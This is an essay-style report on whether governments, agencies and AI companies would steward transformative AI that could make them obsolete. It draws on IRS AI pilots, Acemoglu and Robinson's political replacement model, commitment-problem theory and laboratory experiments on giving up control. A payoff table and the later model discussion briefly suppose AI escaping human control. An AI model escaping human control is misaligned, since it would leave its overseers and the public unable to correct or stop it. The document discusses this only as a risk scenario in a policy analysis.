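# Will Institutions Steward Transformative AI That Threatens Their Own Existence?

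## What it means for AI to make an institution obsolete

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It could replace or push aside the same governments and companies that are in a position to control it. Would they steer it for the public's benefit or for their own survival, and could any rule change the answer?

Suppose an AI system could do all of a tax agency's work: read the returns, choose which to audit, write to taxpayers, weigh their replies and settle what they owe. The legislature asks the agency to supervise the system, because nobody else in government knows tax as well. The system would then take the jobs of the same officials who must report whether it is ready. Because the agency would have little reason to exist once they report that it is ready, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a report that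 it is not ready reflects a real fault or an attempt to protect the agency.

A small part of this is under way at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), Jim Clifford, who directs the agency's return integrity work, described a pilot of an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself. Machine-learning models already flag the anomalies that start suspected fraud cases. Clifford wants the agent to read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build the case and pass the case to an employee for a decision. He said humans will always make the judgments. He gave no deployment date but expects the tool to spread to other parts of the IRS if it does well in testing.

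AI can now do far more than clerical work. As of December 2026, the strongest systems often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

The IRS probably could not supervise a system that did everything, even with the best intentions. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), auditors for the US Congress counted 126 active AI uses at the agency in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Some of that growth reflects late recording, since 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but entered the inventory only in 2023 or later. One research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and the agency had no plan for filling the gap in skills. Several AI tools for building criminal cases were missing from the inventory, and a tool for spotting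 possible insider threats, begun in November 2022, was not listed until June 2025. The IRS agreed with all eight of the auditors' recommendations, but Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a supervisor failed because it lacked the means or the will.

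### Transformative AI, institutions and stewardship

In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the term transformative AI for AI that brings on a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to correct readers, most of whom took the term to mean something smaller. The industrial revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. An AI that replaced one country's tax agency would fall well short of that standard, but one that could replace most agencies and firms would probably meet it.

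The term "transformative AI" does not require AI to think like a human. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer it for that reason, but they complain that writers use it for changes of very different size. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and electricity transformed daily life, but neither changed society as much as the industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that all such changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. A bad decision by an institution that steers the technology may therefore be impossible to correct.

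Social scientists use the word "institution" broadly. *What Are Institutions?* (Hodgson, 2006) defines institutions as durable systems of embedded social rules, which include language, money and table manners. It treats organisations as a special kind of institution that also has a boundary between members and non-members, a principle for who is in charge, and a chain of command. The institutions that matter for AI governance are lasting organisations with their own powers, budgets and rules, such as states, agencies and companies.

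Stewardship is the use of control over a technology for the public's benefit, even when this harms the controller's own interests. That last condition matters most, because an agency that adopts a helpful AI system and gets a bigger budget for it may be a good steward or just a lucky one. Only a choice that goes against the agency's own interests can show which it is. Stewardship competes with the self-preservation incentive, which is the gain that an institution or its leaders get from choices that keep the institution alive and in power.

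### Four kinds of obsolescence

An institution becomes obsolete when it loses its legal existence, its function, or its control over decisions, or when a rival takes its place. One of these can happen without the others.

The legal end of an institution is the easiest kind to put a date on. It comes when, for example, a legislature repeals the statute that set up a tax agency, or an AI company's shareholders vote to wind it up and sell the servers. The work may continue elsewhere.

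An institution that loses its function still exists but has little to do. The OECD's *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives* describes a vision that could leave tax authorities in this position, although the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, presents it as a way to spare taxpayers trouble. Taxation would move into the systems where taxable events happen. If the program that records a sale also calculates and pays the tax, nobody files a return and there is much less to check. An AI company would lose its function in a similar way if its customers could run equally good models on their own machines for free. It might still exist for years with little more than its brand and cash.

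An institution can lose many of its staff without becoming obsolete. Beginning in February 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, removed more than a quarter of the IRS's 100,000 employees, according to *'It’s hard to know exactly what the objective of DOGE was'* (Rogelberg, 2026). *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the agency lost many experienced people because the cuts were so fast, but that its headcount was still in line with historical levels. The IRS kept its legal existence and its function. *Tax administration then and now* (OECD, 2025) found that 60% of tax administrations report falling staff numbers, and that the population and labour force per full-time employee grew by around 15% between 2014 and 2023. The share using AI rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, with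 the latter figure reported by RegFollower, a tax news site. With fewer staff serving more taxpayers, these administrations were far from having no function.

Loss of control to AI is harder to see, because the charter, the budget and the workload can all stay in place. Officials approve what the system recommends because they cannot check it or have no time to. The IRS pilot shows how this might begin. An employee makes the decision, but the agent has assembled and summarised the case, which limits how independent the employee's judgment can be. At an AI company, the equivalent would be AI systems that run the research, propose the next training run and draft the safety assessment, while executives sign off. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) predicts that AI will erode expertise and bypass normal decision-making in civic institutions generally, and calls current systems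 a death sentence for them. That is a strong claim to base on how the systems work. At the IRS, expertise was lost to staffing cuts rather than to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the name for the slow version of this loss across a whole society.

Finally, a rival can replace the institution. A government's rival might be another state, or a private body that serves people better than the state does. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns of an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses legitimacy to private actors equipped with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at all decision-making tasks. A supplier could also become a rival. The IRS has bought AI agents from the software company Salesforce, whose representative said the company does not advocate processing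 tax returns without human review (Axios, *IRS deploys AI agents*, 2025). The article doesn't suggest that Salesforce wants to collect taxes, but if a supplier's system ever did the whole job, the agency would depend on that supplier for everything it was set up to do.

The main threat to an AI company's position is usually a competitor with a better model. Fear of losing its place to that competitor gives the company a reason to hurry, even though fear of losing control of its own AI is a reason to go slowly. Both fears are forms of self-preservation, so knowing that a company wants to survive is not enough to predict whether it will speed up or slow down.

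### The institution and its leaders

The discussion so far has treated an institution as a single actor with one interest. Hodgson accepts this as an abstraction but not as a definition. He notes that mathematicians often treat a satellite as a single particle when calculating its path, though it is not one. Firms and trade unions consist of people whose objectives often conflict. Predicting whether a satellite will break apart requires knowing its internal structure. An analysis of an agency facing its own end likewise has to consider how the people inside it differ in their objectives.

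Leaders may profit from an outcome that ends their organisation. The founders of an AI company can get rich by selling it to a larger firm that absorbs the staff and drops the name. The head of a tax agency might hand its work to a supplier and then take a well-paid job there.

A rough calculation shows why this case is not unusual. Suppose a leader expects to stay in office for *T* more years, and each year is worth *w* to them in pay, status and satisfaction. If the institution ends now, they receive *S*, which includes any payout and whatever their next job brings over those same years. Leaving aside discounting, a leader who considers only their own gain prefers the ending when *S* is greater than *w* × *T*. The comparison does not include how long the institution would otherwise have lasted, so a leader with two years left might prefer to end one that could have served for another century.

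Conversely, leaders with a lot to lose may keep an institution going after its purpose has gone, or resist a handover that would achieve its purpose better than they can.

At the IRS, the people who decided the agency's size were mostly not the people whose jobs depended on it. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2025), reported that Treasury leaders expected AI to help offset the workforce cuts. A year later, the agency's chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). It is therefore unsafe to assume that an institution's leaders will defend it, though none of this proves that these leaders were wrong or that they gained from their decisions.

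Leaders also change while the institution stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes an organisation as a structure of roles that people occupy and that others could have occupied instead. It adds that influential occupants leave their mark, as Churchill did on the British government during the Second World War. An agency might therefore be a good steward under one head and a poor one under the next, even if its statute and budget stay the same.

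### When self-preservation harms the public and when it protects it

Whether an institution's self-preservation is harmful depends on whether the outcome is good for the public and whether the institution survives it. The tax agency can illustrate all four combinations.

| | The institution survives | The institution becomes obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| **Good for the public** | AI catches more fraud and the agency keeps a useful role. Self-preservation and stewardship point the same way. | Accurate tax software leaves the agency with nothing to do. Self-preservation harms the public if the agency blocks the software. |
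| **Bad for the public** | The agency keeps its powers and uses AI to watch everyone's spending. Self-preservation gives it no reason to stop. | AI escapes human control, and the agency loses its authority along with everyone else. Self-preservation protects the public if the agency helps to stop it. |

Most of the worry about institutions is that they will block good outcomes that threaten them. The case for leaving them some self-preservation is that humans could lose control of AI, and a government that refused to be replaced would then be defending its citizens as well as itself. That defence depends on who runs the government. A leader for whom *S* exceeds *w* × *T* will put up little resistance, whether the outcome is good or bad.

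An institution can do well while the public does badly, and this case gets less attention than it should. Bullock and colleagues describe an extreme form, a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AGI for surveillance and control. A design that only guarantees the survival of existing institutions would not protect against this.

The table is also simpler than reality. "The public" includes people who gain and people who lose, and nobody knows for certain beforehand whether an outcome will be good. An agency that blocks software will call it unsafe whether the software is excellent or dangerous. We might be able to distinguish the two cases by checking whether the agency states in advance what test result would change its mind, and lets somebody else run the test.

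### What a threatened institution can do

An institution with some control over the technology has roughly five options:

- It can block, by refusing approval or getting the legislature to ban the system. Rulers have a reason of their own to do this, the political replacement effect: their reluctance to allow an innovation that makes their removal more likely.
- It can slow things down with longer pilots and further reviews.
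- It can capture the technology, for instance by insisting that only the agency may run the system and then using it to extend the agency's powers.
- It can redirect the technology towards uses that leave its own role intact. The IRS pilot has this form, with the agent preparing the case and an employee deciding it, whatever the motive behind it.
- It can accept the change and help with the handover.

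None of these is stewardship in itself. An agency would fail as a steward if it accepted a system that nobody can control, and it could do a lot of good by slowing down a system with real faults.

Delay does not prove a motive either. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a fraud-detection system in which the model flagged fraudulent firms and inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently. It had never had a clear process for acting on the flags, which could explain a delay that looks like obstruction.

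### What the evidence can and cannot show

No institution has yet had to govern transformative AI, so the evidence on how one would behave is all indirect. Formal models show when a self-interested ruler or firm would block a technology under given assumptions, but not whether real rulers meet those assumptions. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the experimenter decides who faces which choice about giving up control. However, the stakes are usually small, and volunteers have no staff to protect or budget to lose.

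Records of how long public bodies last cover many cases, but the rate at which agencies are abolished does not show whether the public was better off without any of them. Studies of firms facing replacement can measure what the firms did and what it cost them, but the results are hard to apply to states, which do not face a market in the same way. Historical cases involve real power and sometimes include a record of what rulers said in private. However, scholars tend to pick these cases because something striking happened, so they are a poor guide to how often such things happen.

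The conduct of AI companies and governments so far is valuable evidence because it involves the right actors and the right technology. But it covers only a few years, much of it is what the institutions say about themselves, and their behaviour may change once the threat to their existence is close. Only scenarios and expert estimates deal directly with transformative AI, but they are opinion. Trials of governance designs show whether a rule held when an institution wanted to get round it, though the institutions in those trials did not have transformative AI to help them.

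## Formal models of when power holders block a technology

Some rulers have fought technologies that would have made their countries richer and increased their own tax revenue. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains this with a model of the political replacement effect, in which a ruler blocks a technology despite knowing that it would be good for the country. The name echoes Kenneth Arrow's "replacement effect", which concerns monopolies that are slow to innovate.

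### The Acemoglu-Robinson model

The players are identical citizens, a ruler and an endless supply of challengers. They all want as much income as possible over time, but value future income less than present income. A ruler who loses office gets nothing from then on.

Output depends on the state of technology. A new technology multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1, and costs nothing to adopt. Acemoglu and Robinson count legal and economic reforms as technology too, so the model also covers a ruler who refuses to protect property rights. Each period runs in this order:

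1. The country starts with the technology it had at the end of the last period.
2. The ruler adopts the new technology or blocks it.
3. Chance determines what it would cost the country to replace the ruler.
4. The citizens see this cost and decide whether to replace the ruler.
5. If there is a new ruler, that ruler decides whether to adopt the technology.
6. Whoever now holds office sets the tax.

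Above a certain tax rate, citizens would earn more from informal work that nobody can tax. Every ruler therefore charges exactly that rate, and a ruler's income rises in proportion to output.

Politics enters the model in step 3, through the cost of replacing the ruler. This cost, as a share of output, is equally likely to take any value in a range one unit wide. The range is centered on μ if the ruler has adopted the technology and on γμ if the ruler has blocked it, where γ is at least 1. So μ measures the ruler's advantage over challengers, and γ measures how much of that advantage adoption would destroy. The cost can be negative, for instance when the ruler is so incompetent that the country gains from the change.

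The working paper in which the model first circulated, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), offers three possible reasons why adopting a technology would make a ruler easier to replace. The technology may enrich rivals, as industry enriched the bourgeoisie. It may change which regions are likely to rebel, so that a ruler who used to keep troops in the few dangerous ones has to spread them over the whole country. Or it may change what the job requires, in which case a ruler who has survived so far, and so probably suits present conditions, may not suit the new ones. The model's result depends on adoption making rulers easier to replace. Otherwise, adoption would only make them richer and more popular, and no ruler would block it.

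The citizens' decision is simple. Any newcomer will adopt the technology, because someone who has just taken office gains from a larger tax base and has already survived the period's danger. Replacing a ruler who has adopted therefore brings no extra technology, and the citizens do it only if the cost is negative. Replacing a ruler who has blocked brings a gain of α − 1, so they do it whenever the cost is lower than that. The ruler's chance of survival is then ½ + μ after adopting and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after blocking, though neither can go below 0 or above 1. Since office is worth α times as much with the technology, the ruler adopts when

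α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

Take a technology that raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and destroys two thirds of the ruler's advantage (γ = 3). These figures are only an illustration, but they show the model's best-known result:

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival after adopting | The same × 1.1 | Chance of survival after blocking | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fierce competition) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
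| 0.15 (some security) | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.85 | Block |
| 0.45 (deep entrenchment) | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Adopt |

A ruler with no advantage over challengers adopts the technology because the citizens would throw out one who refused. A deeply entrenched ruler adopts it for the extra revenue, since it hardly threatens their rule. A ruler in between does better by blocking it, because they are fairly safe now and would be much less safe after adopting it. With these figures, this is the case for any μ between about 0.08 and 0.41.

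More political competition can therefore make blocking more likely. A reform that slightly weakened a deeply entrenched ruler might lead them to block a technology they would otherwise have allowed.

Blocking always harms the country in this model, because a planner who cared only about output would adopt every time. If one ruler benefits from blocking, every later ruler does too. Technology then advances only when a newcomer takes over and adopts an improvement, and that newcomer goes on to block the next one.

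Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret nineteenth-century industrialisation. In their account, the landed aristocracies of Britain and, later, Germany felt secure enough to allow it, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary controlled politics but feared losing their position, so they blocked it. The working paper adds the United States as the case of strong political competition. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Acemoglu and Robinson judged each elite's security from historical accounts rather than from a separate measure of μ.

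### High stakes and foreign threats

Rulers often receive income from holding office that has little to do with technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. Acemoglu and Robinson add a fixed rent of this kind to the model. The rent makes blocking more likely, because a ruler who loses office also loses the rent, and adopting the technology doesn't increase it. A better-educated workforce makes blocking less likely, because it raises the gain from new technology relative to the rent.

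Constitutions therefore affect blocking in two ways, by changing how easy a ruler is to remove and by limiting how much a ruler can extract while in office. The second effect is more dependable, because in the model reducing what a ruler can extract never encourages blocking, whereas changing a ruler's security can encourage or discourage it. If the rent is fixed, it shrinks relative to tax revenue as newcomers advance technology, and the country may eventually reach a level at which rulers stop blocking for good, though this could take a very long time.

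Foreign threats also reduce blocking. Suppose another country may invade and depose the ruler, and is more likely to succeed if the economy is backward. Blocking then protects the ruler from the citizens but exposes the ruler to the invader. In the illustration above, a ruler with μ = 0.10 blocks when there is no threat, because adopting is worth 0.66 and blocking 0.70. A serious threat multiplies the value of adopting relative to blocking by a further 1.1, which makes the comparison 0.73 to 0.70, so the ruler adopts. The ruler with μ = 0.15 still blocks. In this version of the model, the threat can never multiply the relative value of adopting by more than 1.1, because the chance of escaping invasion rises only in proportion to output. The effect would be much stronger for a technology that decided wars outright.

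### A simplified version

The main trade-off fits on one line. What follows is a simplification, not Acemoglu and Robinson's own condition. Let *q* be the chance that the ruler loses office and *V* the value of keeping it, with 0 for blocking and 1 for adopting. A ruler who gets nothing after losing office adopts when

(1 − q₁)V₁ ≥ (1 − q₀)V₀.

Suppose that office is worth 100 to a ruler without the technology and 150 with it, and that a ruler who blocks the technology has a 5% chance of losing office. Blocking is then worth 95. Adopting is worth 150 × (1 − q₁), where q₁ is the chance of losing office after adopting, so blocking is the better choice once q₁ passes about 0.37.

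Suppose that a rival state will adopt the technology whatever this ruler does, and that this raises the ruler's chance of losing office after a refusal to 50%. Blocking is then worth only 50, and the threshold rises to about 0.67, so the ruler would accept a technology that is more likely than not to end their rule. Higher stakes lower the threshold. Without the rival, if office also brings a fixed rent of 200, so that V₀ is 300 and V₁ is 350, the threshold falls to about 0.19.

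Both versions assume that office is worth more after adoption. This is reasonable for a ruler who taxes the whole economy, but it may be wrong for an agency that the technology leaves with nothing to do. If V₁ were 80, the head of such an agency would block the technology even with no chance of dismissal. The prospect of losing its function can therefore lead an agency to block a technology without any political replacement effect.

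### Why the winners do not buy the ruler out

A technology that benefits the country as a whole should leave enough money to compensate the ruler. Suppose the citizens promised a pension worth 60 to a ruler who adopts the technology and then loses office. In the simplified version, the ruler would then adopt if the probability of removal, q₁, were at most about 0.61, instead of 0.37. With a pension worth 95, the ruler would adopt even if removal were certain.

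The Coase theorem in economics says that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the arrangement that produces the most, whoever owns what at the start. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) asks whether societies likewise end up with efficient policies whoever holds power. He concludes that they do not, and cites European colonisation and the division of Korea as evidence.

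His explanation is the commitment problem. Contracts work because the state enforces them, but no higher authority can enforce a contract with whoever controls the state. A ruler who keeps power therefore cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later. If the ruler gives up power, the citizens cannot credibly promise to keep paying, because the former ruler can no longer make them.

Acemoglu shows this with a model in which citizens can work openly, where the ruler can take everything they produce, or informally, where they produce less but keep it. Suppose citizens make 20 a year informally, after allowing for their effort, and the ruler gets 10 from natural resources. If the citizens worked openly, they would make 50, and the total would double from 30 to 60. With enforceable contracts, the ruler could promise to take no more than, say, 30, or could step down in return for a payment of 30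 a year. Without such contracts, the ruler would take everything once the citizens had done the work, and the citizens would stop paying once the ruler had stepped down. Everyone foresees this, so the citizens keep working informally and the country stays poor.

The two sides deal with each other year after year, so the threat of ending cooperation can partly replace a contract. But the temptation to grab everything grows with how much there is to grab. Acemoglu finds that an agreement may have to keep output below its best level, through taxes that discourage investment, to stop the ruler from breaking it.

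In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) found the same mechanism in models of coups, secessionist wars, preventive wars and political parties that make their policies hard to repeal, and derived a general condition under which no deal can prevent waste. Each side can secure some amount for itself whatever the other does, and the bargaining surplus is what remains of the total after subtracting both amounts. If one side's secure amount will grow by more than the surplus from one period to the next, and something like this happens on every path that avoids waste, then every equilibrium is wasteful, even when both sides know everything about each other.

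A numerical example of a buyout shows how this works. Suppose a new technology yields 10 a year forever, and everyone values next year's income at 90% of this year's. The stream is then worth 100. If the ruler blocks the technology, the ruler can secure 60 and leave the challengers with 20, but the other 20 is wasted. If the ruler allows it, the challengers will be strong enough by next year to secure 80.

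The challengers would need to offer the ruler at least 60. They can hand over all of this year's 10. From next year the stream will again be worth 100, but the challengers would break any promise that left them with less than 80, so they can credibly promise only 20, which is worth 18 today. Their best offer is therefore 28, and the ruler blocks, although a payment of 70 would have left both sides better off if anyone could have guaranteed it. In Powell's terms, the challengers' power grows by 52 (90% of 80, minus 20), while the surplus is only 20.

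This deal fails because the change is too fast. If the challengers could secure only 40 next year, they could credibly promise the other 60, which is worth 54 today. An offer of 64 would then be enough.

*Power and Inefficient Institutions* (Busch and Muthoo, 2025) assumes that challengers cannot borrow money to pay power holders at once. In one example, landlords in poor villages refuse a land reform that would raise production. The reform would weaken their position as employers and lenders, and the villagers have no savings or credit to compensate them with. Busch and Muthoo find that inefficient arrangements are more likely to last when bargaining power is very unequal, and less likely when the gains from change are large. Large AI companies, unlike these villagers, can raise a lot of money, but it isn't clear how much would persuade a government to give up control of a country, or who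 would be entitled to receive it.

The commitment problem is less serious for institutions that have a state above them. When one AI company buys another, a court can make the buyer pay. A legislature that closes an agency can write severance pay into law, but it can change the law later. Buyouts should therefore be easiest for companies, harder for agencies and hardest for governments, unless something other than the state, perhaps an AI system, could enforce the agreement.

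### The present state of the theory

Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, distinguishes two reasons for resisting a technology. "Economic losers" resist because it would cut their income and they cannot tax the people who gain. "Political losers" resist because they would lose the power to claim a share of the gains. Acemoglu and Robinson had argued in 2006 that political losses matter more, because a group that keeps its power can usually take some of the gains. This is persuasive for governments, but a tax agency cannot award itself part of what taxpayers save, so it can easily be an economic loser.

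The lecture also adds time to the comparison. The elite gets u_C a year if it resists. If it allows the technology, it gets a higher income, u_A, in the first year. After that it loses power with probability *p* and receives only u_B, which is less than u_C, or else it keeps power and u_A for good. The elite resists if it values next year's income at more than a fraction δ* of this year's, where

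δ* = (u_A − u_C) / (p × (u_A − u_B)).

With u_C = 100, u_A = 150, u_B = 40 and *p* = 0.6, δ* is about 0.76. An elite that values next year's income at 90% of this year's will block the technology, while one that values it at 70% will allow it. Patience, which usually encourages investment, here encourages blocking because the gain comes immediately and the loss of power comes later. A leader who expects to leave soon has much the same incentives as an impatient elite. The people most likely to betray an institution for personal gain may therefore also be the least likely to block a technology that threatens it.

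Besides adopting or blocking a technology, rulers can adopt a restricted version of it. Acemoglu points out that an elite may prefer a version that produces less but is safer for the elite, perhaps with more surveillance or with the new businesses in its own hands. In the simplified condition, if the full technology has a q₁ of 0.4, adopting it is worth 90 to the ruler and blocking it is worth 95. A restricted version that makes office worth 120, with a 10% chance of removal, is worth 108. The ruler will therefore choose the restricted version, which outsiders may well mistake for progress.

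The lecture is more tentative about AI. Acemoglu suggests that AI may be a "critical juncture", a period of disruption in which small differences between countries' institutions lead to very different outcomes. He mostly discusses whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive, not whether rulers will allow it. He calls the framework embryonic and says it is an open question when such periods improve institutions, when they harden resistance and when they end in state collapse. He also notes that there is very little research on the political economy of technology choices.

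### How well the models fit AI

Powell doubted that his own condition explains many wars, because differences in economic growth usually shift military power too slowly. AI might shift power faster. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores what he calls a tail risk, in which a few companies control much of the world's cognitive labour and can harm a country by denying it access, much as a national strike would. If that happened within a few years, Powell's condition could well hold between governments and AI companies, or between states. But faster change would also bring the gains forward. The buyout above fell short by 32, so it would have succeeded if the technology had produced an extra 32 in its first year and the ruler had received all of it. The outcome depends on whether the gains arrive before the power shifts, and nobody knows whether they would with AI.

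In Carvalho's scenario, AI could also make rulers safer. Throughout history elites have needed the population to work and fight. If AI and robots did both, a ruler who adopted them would have less to fear from the citizens, and q₁ might be lower than q₀. In that case the models predict quick adoption and no blocking. The commitment problem remains, but it now hurts the public, because citizens cannot hold the ruler to a promise to share the gains. Carvalho expects that elites in this position would have no incentive to support a universal basic income. Using the political replacement effect to predict how governments will treat AI therefore requires first deciding whether AI weakens or strengthens rulers.

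A ruler will probably not know q₁ in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8. The average, 0.45, is above the threshold of 0.37, so the ruler blocks, even though adoption would have been safe half the time. If the ruler could learn q₁ before deciding, the expected payoff would be 115, compared with 95 for blocking and 82.5 for adopting blindly. Uncertainty therefore gives even a purely selfish ruler a reason to support trials, provided the trials can be stopped.

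Some outcomes, such as humans losing control of AI altogether, would leave no ruler in office anywhere. How much this risk deters a ruler depends on whether the ruler's choice affects it. If the risk is the same either way because somebody else will build the system, it reduces both sides of the condition equally, and a selfish ruler decides as if it did not exist.

If only the ruler's own adoption creates the danger, the danger is a reason not to adopt, but often not a strong enough one. With a q₁ of 0.2 and a further 15% chance of catastrophe, adopting is still worth 102 to the ruler, compared with 95 for blocking. The ruler accepts the 15% chance because *V* includes only the value of office, not what citizens would lose. Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out such losses because every technology in it is good for the country. Blocking is therefore always bad for the country in their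 model, and foreign threats help by discouraging it. If the technology were dangerous, the same threats would push rulers into a race to adopt it, and an entrenched ruler who refused to join might make everyone better off.

The models also assume that rulers judge their chances correctly. A ruler who believes that q₁ is 0.2 when it is really 0.6 will adopt, expecting 120 and getting something worth 60. One who makes the opposite mistake will block a technology that was no threat. In his paper on the Coase theorem, Acemoglu takes seriously the rival theory that bad policies come from mistaken beliefs and not from self-interest. He accepts that this could explain why North and South Korea chose different economic systems after 1945, but argues that it cannot explain why the North's leaders kept theirs once the results were plain. The two halves had about the same income per person in 1950,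 and by the late 1990s the South's was some ten times higher. That argument depends on decades of visible results, which a ruler deciding whether to allow transformative AI would not have. Honest mistakes could therefore account for much more of what rulers do, whether they allow the technology or block it.

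## Laboratory experiments on giving up control

The formal models assume that rulers value power only for the income it brings, and that deals to buy rulers out fail because nobody can enforce them. Experimenters can test each assumption separately because they set the payoffs and decide which promises are binding.

### Buying out a ruler

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, turned Acemoglu's model of a ruler and citizens into a computer game. They recruited 160 students at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina and made half of them rulers and half citizens, though the instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. If the citizen does no work, the pair has 1 point between them, counting the value of the citizen's leisure. If the citizen works as hard as possible, the pair has 2.5. Each round runs as follows:

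1. The citizen promises the ruler a payment for giving up the power to tax.
2. The ruler gives up that power, or keeps it and promises a certain tax.
3. The citizen decides how hard to work.
4. Whoever now holds power keeps their promise if it is binding, and otherwise chooses a new amount.

Each student played four paid rounds under one of four treatments, which differed only in whose promises were binding.

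| Whose promises bind | Total points, predicted | Total points, actual | Rulers giving up power, predicted | Rulers giving up power, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 0% | 10% |
| The ruler's, with 25% probability | 1.88 | 1.53 | 0% | 3.7% |
| The ruler's, with 75% probability | 2.50 | 1.96 | 0% | 2.5% |
| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 100% | 51% |

Strong guarantees raised the total by 0.4 to 0.5 points, or roughly 30%, compared with no guarantee or a weak one. A 25% guarantee, which binds one time in four, made no detectable difference, possibly in part because the students found it confusing. Only about 28% of them correctly answered a quiz question about how hard to work under such a guarantee, while at least 78% got each of the other questions right. The experiment is therefore better evidence that strong guarantees work than that weak ones fail.

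Players with no guarantees did better than the theory predicted. A selfish citizen should do no work for a ruler who can take everything, but these citizens put in about a quarter of the maximum effort even when the ruler kept power. One ruler in ten gave up power in return for a promise that the citizen was free to break, and these rulers received 0.59 points on average instead of the predicted zero. Galiani and colleagues think altruism and reciprocity explain much of this. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, likewise found that secure property rights had only a limited effect on how efficiently people bargained. Some deals that the models rule out may therefore succeed through goodwill, at least between students who have no history of conflict.

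The 51% is more discouraging. These rulers knew that the citizen would have to pay, yet about half of them refused the offer. This does not have to mean they loved power, since the offers they refused averaged 0.74 points and they went on to earn 1.02 by staying. The offers that rulers accepted averaged 1.19. In theory 0.5 should have been enough, because citizens should have stopped working when the ruler refused to leave. Most kept working, so it took a larger offer to get rulers to leave.

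Any payment between about 1 and 2 points would have left both sides better off, so the citizens who failed had offered too little. They could make only one offer per round and could not haggle. People seem to do better when they can negotiate freely. In a doctoral thesis, Zhang reports an experiment in which events made an existing contract unsuitable. Both sides had the same information, and enforcement cost nothing. Nearly all pairs tried to renegotiate, and most succeeded.

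### Keeping control at a cost

A ruler in that game who gave up power also gave up the income from taxing. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) used a series of experiments with 504 people in Zurich, mostly students, to test whether people keep control when giving it up would make them richer.

In their game, a "principal" and an "agent" must choose one card for both of them. One card is face up and gives each player 10 points. Another 35 are face down. One of these is the principal's favourite, one is the agent's favourite, and the rest give nothing. The principal starts with the right to decide but can hand it to the agent. Each player can then spend points on a better chance of seeing all the cards. The player without the right to decide recommends a card, and the other chooses. Each pair plays one round together, and the main treatments last ten rounds.

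Each player's favourite card paid that player 40 points. When the agent's favourite paid the principal 20, the principal earned more by keeping control, and principals handed it over in only about 15% of rounds. When it paid the principal 35, a principal who wanted only money should always have handed over control, because the agent would search harder and the principal would lose little. In the two treatments with this payoff, principals did so in 35.5% and 42.7% of rounds. Those who handed over control earned 30% and 45% more, respectively, than those who kept it. In the second treatment, the agents also gained from the handover.

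Pessimism about the agents does not explain this reluctance. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search, and calculated what each would have earned by handing over control. By their own expectations, principals who kept control would have gained from handing it over in 68% of cases in one treatment and 92% in the other. Inexperience explains only part of the reluctance. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for handing over control, the handover rate rose at first but averaged only 56.5% over the last 25 rounds.

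Principals particularly disliked being overruled. Some handed over control, found their own favourite card, and then watched the agent choose a different one. They earned exactly what they would have earned if they had found nothing and the agent had chosen the same card. Yet they were much less likely to hand over control in the next round, and about as likely to do so as principals whose last round had produced only the 10-point card. In another test, Fehr and colleagues stopped principals from searching after a handover, so that agents could not overrule them. The handover rate was 67%, compared with 41% in a similar game where overruling was possible, although each version had only about 30 participants. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people avoid situations where they will find out what they gave up.

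If officials react in the same way, a tax agency may resist an AI system more when its staff still assess every case and the system overrides them than when they no longer assess cases. But staff who still assess cases are also the most likely to notice when the system is wrong.

### The size of the premium

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measures in money how much people value control itself. A principal chooses whether to let an agent decide by setting the minimum effort the agent must make. At that minimum, the principal should be indifferent between keeping control and handing it over. Later, the principal sees the possible payoffs from each option as a lottery in which nobody has control, and states the smallest certain sum they would accept in place of each lottery.

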